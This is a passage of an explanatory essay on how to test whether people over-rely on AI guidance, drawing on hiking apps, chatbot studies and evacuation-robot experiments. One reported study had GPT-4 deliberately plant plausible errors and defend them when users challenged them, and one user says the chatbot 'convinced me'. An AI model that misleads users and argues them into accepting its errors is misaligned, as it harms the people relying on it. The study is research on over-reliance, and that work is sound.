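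The difference between the groups therefore comes entirely from how often they followed the app. Group A mainly needs to learn how often the app is wrong and how bad a wrong turn can be. Group B needs help recognising bad recommendations, such as a notice that the trail data are two years old. This version of the calculation compares the groups with perfect choices. Guo and colleagues use a fairer standard, the best a perfectly rational person could do with the information available. They also count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree, because agreement doesn't show whom the person would follow.

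Their method can also explain a puzzling pattern in earlier experiments. People with an AI's help did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they followed it too little, yet most of their losses came from accepting its wrong answers. Both results could occur if people followed the AI about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases.

### What a sound trial needs

Trials should use errors that the guide actually makes, such as recommending a summer route in January or a path that a landslide has removed. If testers plant absurd errors, participants will catch them and seem more careful than they are.

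Errors should also be about as common in the trial as in real use. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that the accuracy people observe affects their reliance more than the accuracy they read about. If 40% of the advice in a trial were wrong, people would learn to doubt the guide, and testers would be measuring doubt that the trial had caused. But realistic error rates require large trials. To measure how often people follow wrong advice to within 5 percentage points, testers need about 384 pieces of wrong advice if the true rate is near half. If the guide is wrong 2% of the time and each participant makes 20 decisions, that takes 960 people. If testers instead planted one error per person, at a random point late in the session, they would need only 384 people, but the error rate would rise to 5%.

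If real users will face time pressure, participants should too, and a second group should make the same choices without a time limit to show how much the pressure matters. Both groups also need real alternatives to the guide, such as a signpost, a paper map, a ranger's phone number, and the option to wait or turn back. If participants can only accept or reject the guide's advice, the trial can't show whether they would have looked for better information.

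The testers should then repeat the trial after several weeks of normal use. The half-hour session that Ventura and colleagues ran can't show how a season of ski touring would change people's trust, and Raees and Papangelis note that few experiments track how reliance develops. Some participants will have deleted the app by then, and the testers need to include them. Otherwise, trust may appear to have grown only because the sceptics left.

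The choice of participants matters too. Lay volunteers or online workers did the tasks in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Such people can reasonably represent users of a hiking app if they hike, but they are poor stand-ins for avalanche forecasters, who know the subject and work with the same tools every day.

### Signs of over-reliance on chatbots

Chatbots are harder to test because their answers rarely come down to one recommendation. A chatbot's hiking plan may include a good packing list, an impossible timetable and a closed trailhead, and the user may change half of it over ten messages. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that agreement rates and changes of mind no longer measure reliance well in such conversations. They suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text the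 user keeps in the final version, whether the user opens the sources, and how reliance changes from message to message.

They would also judge reliance by its outcome, counting it as appropriate when someone follows the chatbot and reaches their goal. This suits writing tasks better than mountain travel, where people can follow bad advice and still arrive safely. If only one unstable slope in five avalanches when somebody skis it, four out of five skiers who wrongly trusted a chatbot about such a slope would be counted as having relied on it appropriately.

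Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in what people do at the keyboard. They gave 77 people from two universities three kinds of task to do with help from GPT-4, each with a 15-minute limit: ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. They had instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors and to defend them when challenged. The trip plan, for example, had 20 errors, including invented places and wrong admission prices.

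A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. For the article and the trip, the researchers measured over-reliance by the share of planted errors left in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared each person's results with and without the chatbot. Software then grouped similar stretches of behaviour, and five patterns stood out:

| Task | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
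|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copied and pasted 5 or 6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Copied 1 to 3 times a minute and sometimes edited the result |
| Article and trip | Did not show this pattern | Read the instructions closely at the start |
| Survival ranking | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then did the ranking themselves |
| Article | Moved long blocks of text after a quick look | Corrected particular words and sentences |
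| Survival ranking | Hesitated, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer | Did not show this pattern |

In the last pattern, seen in only nine people, the person noticed that something might be wrong and then asked the chatbot that had made the error to settle it. One wrote that after discussing the disagreement, the chatbot "convinced me". A hiker does the same thing by asking a chatbot, "Are you sure there's no snow?"

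These patterns are correlations. Someone may paste whole paragraphs because they are short of time, and the tasks carried little risk. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to find the errors that remained in the trip plans, so the scores also depend on its marking. They acknowledge having too little data to predict who is over-relying. Their findings are a better basis for small prompts to users than for judgements about individuals. For instance, they suggest that when a user keeps pasting text, the software could highlight the names and numbers that need checking. In a hiking plan, those would be the distances, the times and the trailhead.

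### Whether reliance is the right thing to measure

All the behavioural tests described here measure what people do with advice. In October 2026, Benk and Sokol criticised the field for reducing trust calibration to this behaviour. They argue that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance differently but measure them in largely the same way, by making a system more or less trustworthy and seeing how much people rely on it.

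They also object to what such tests leave out. Before a hiker chooses a path, she chooses how to decide. She might follow a rule such as turning back at noon, take one small step at a time, or hand the decision to an app. A test of reliance covers only the last. Advice can also change what she wants. If a chatbot's description of a summit persuades her to try it, the chatbot has changed the goal against which testers would judge its advice.

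For deciding whether an app is safe to release, testing whether people follow its advice seems better than measuring their trust in it. A skier who distrusts the app but skis the slope it recommends is in the same danger as one who believes in it completely. Measuring reliance alone is less useful for improving the app, because it doesn't show why people followed the advice. In the mock fire at Georgia Tech, for example, testers couldn't tell from the number of followers which people had missed the exit sign and which, if any, had seen it and preferred the robot. Testers should therefore record what people looked at and which alternatives they considered, as well as where they went.

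Guo and colleagues reply more technically, by defining reliance better. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only when the options, their probabilities and the costs are already settled. The example with the two groups relied on such assumptions. The cost ratio is the smaller difficulty, because testers can report results for a range of ratios, and group B did better at every ratio above 1.5. Listing all the options is harder. Testers can let people wait, turn back or call for help, and can score the whole journey instead of each fork, but they can't score a choice they didn't think to include.

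### Testing people for emergencies

Real emergencies would provide the best evidence. But they are rare, hard to predict and sometimes unique (Nayyar, 2023, *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*). The substitutes all have weaknesses. According to *The impact of security countermeasures on human behavior during active shooter incidents*, case studies are limited to existing data, interviews rely on people's memories, which can be faulty, and drills don't stir enough emotion for people to behave as they would in danger.

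Researchers can create some stress by putting money at risk. In *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms*, Shipman, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) staged an attack in a sports hall for 80 people, in groups of 5 to 11. Participants expected to earn up to £40, or only £5 if they "failed", and didn't know what failing meant. After five minutes of other tasks, an actor stormed in and shouted that anyone he touched would lose the money. Another 55 people faced the same attacker in virtual reality, among computer-controlled figures that the researchers had presented as other participants.

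The two groups reported almost identical emotions and their movements differed little, so virtual reality may be able to replace a physical drill at much lower risk. The comparison doesn't show that either version resembles a real knife attack, because participants in both could lose at most £35. The participants were also fit and mostly young, and the researchers excluded anyone with a stress-related illness. That was the ethical choice, but it left out people whom a real attack might affect most.

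Surprising participants requires some deception, and researchers disagree about how much is acceptable. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) explains that psychologists allow it if the benefits justify it and participants learn the truth afterwards. Economists worry that people who have been deceived once will expect tricks in every later experiment. People find an omission more acceptable than a lie. Nayyar and colleagues used an omission in their evacuation trials, telling volunteers that they would meet a robot but not that an alarm would go off. They turned away close acquaintances of the experimenters and anyone who had taken part in their earlier studies.

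Tests of warnings carry a further risk, because a staged alarm is a false alarm. Someone who runs from fake smoke may later respond more slowly to real smoke, so the test could cause the cry-wolf effect it was meant to study. Afterwards, the researchers should tell participants that the building's own alarm was not part of the experiment, if that is true, and that they should still leave when it sounds.

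Testers can't ethically plant a wrong turn on a dangerous mountain, but they can plant errors in a plan that people make at home, as Liu and colleagues did with Copenhagen, and correct every one before anyone sets out. They can also study mistakes that the guide has already made. If an app kept routing hikers along a closed path until its operator noticed, testers could use its logs to count how many hikers turned round at the barrier and how many climbed over it.

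Volunteers in a trial know they are safe, so the share who follow a guide there is a weak estimate of the share who would follow it in a fire or on an avalanche slope. A comparison between two versions of the same warning is more likely to hold in a real emergency, since both groups know equally well that they are safe.
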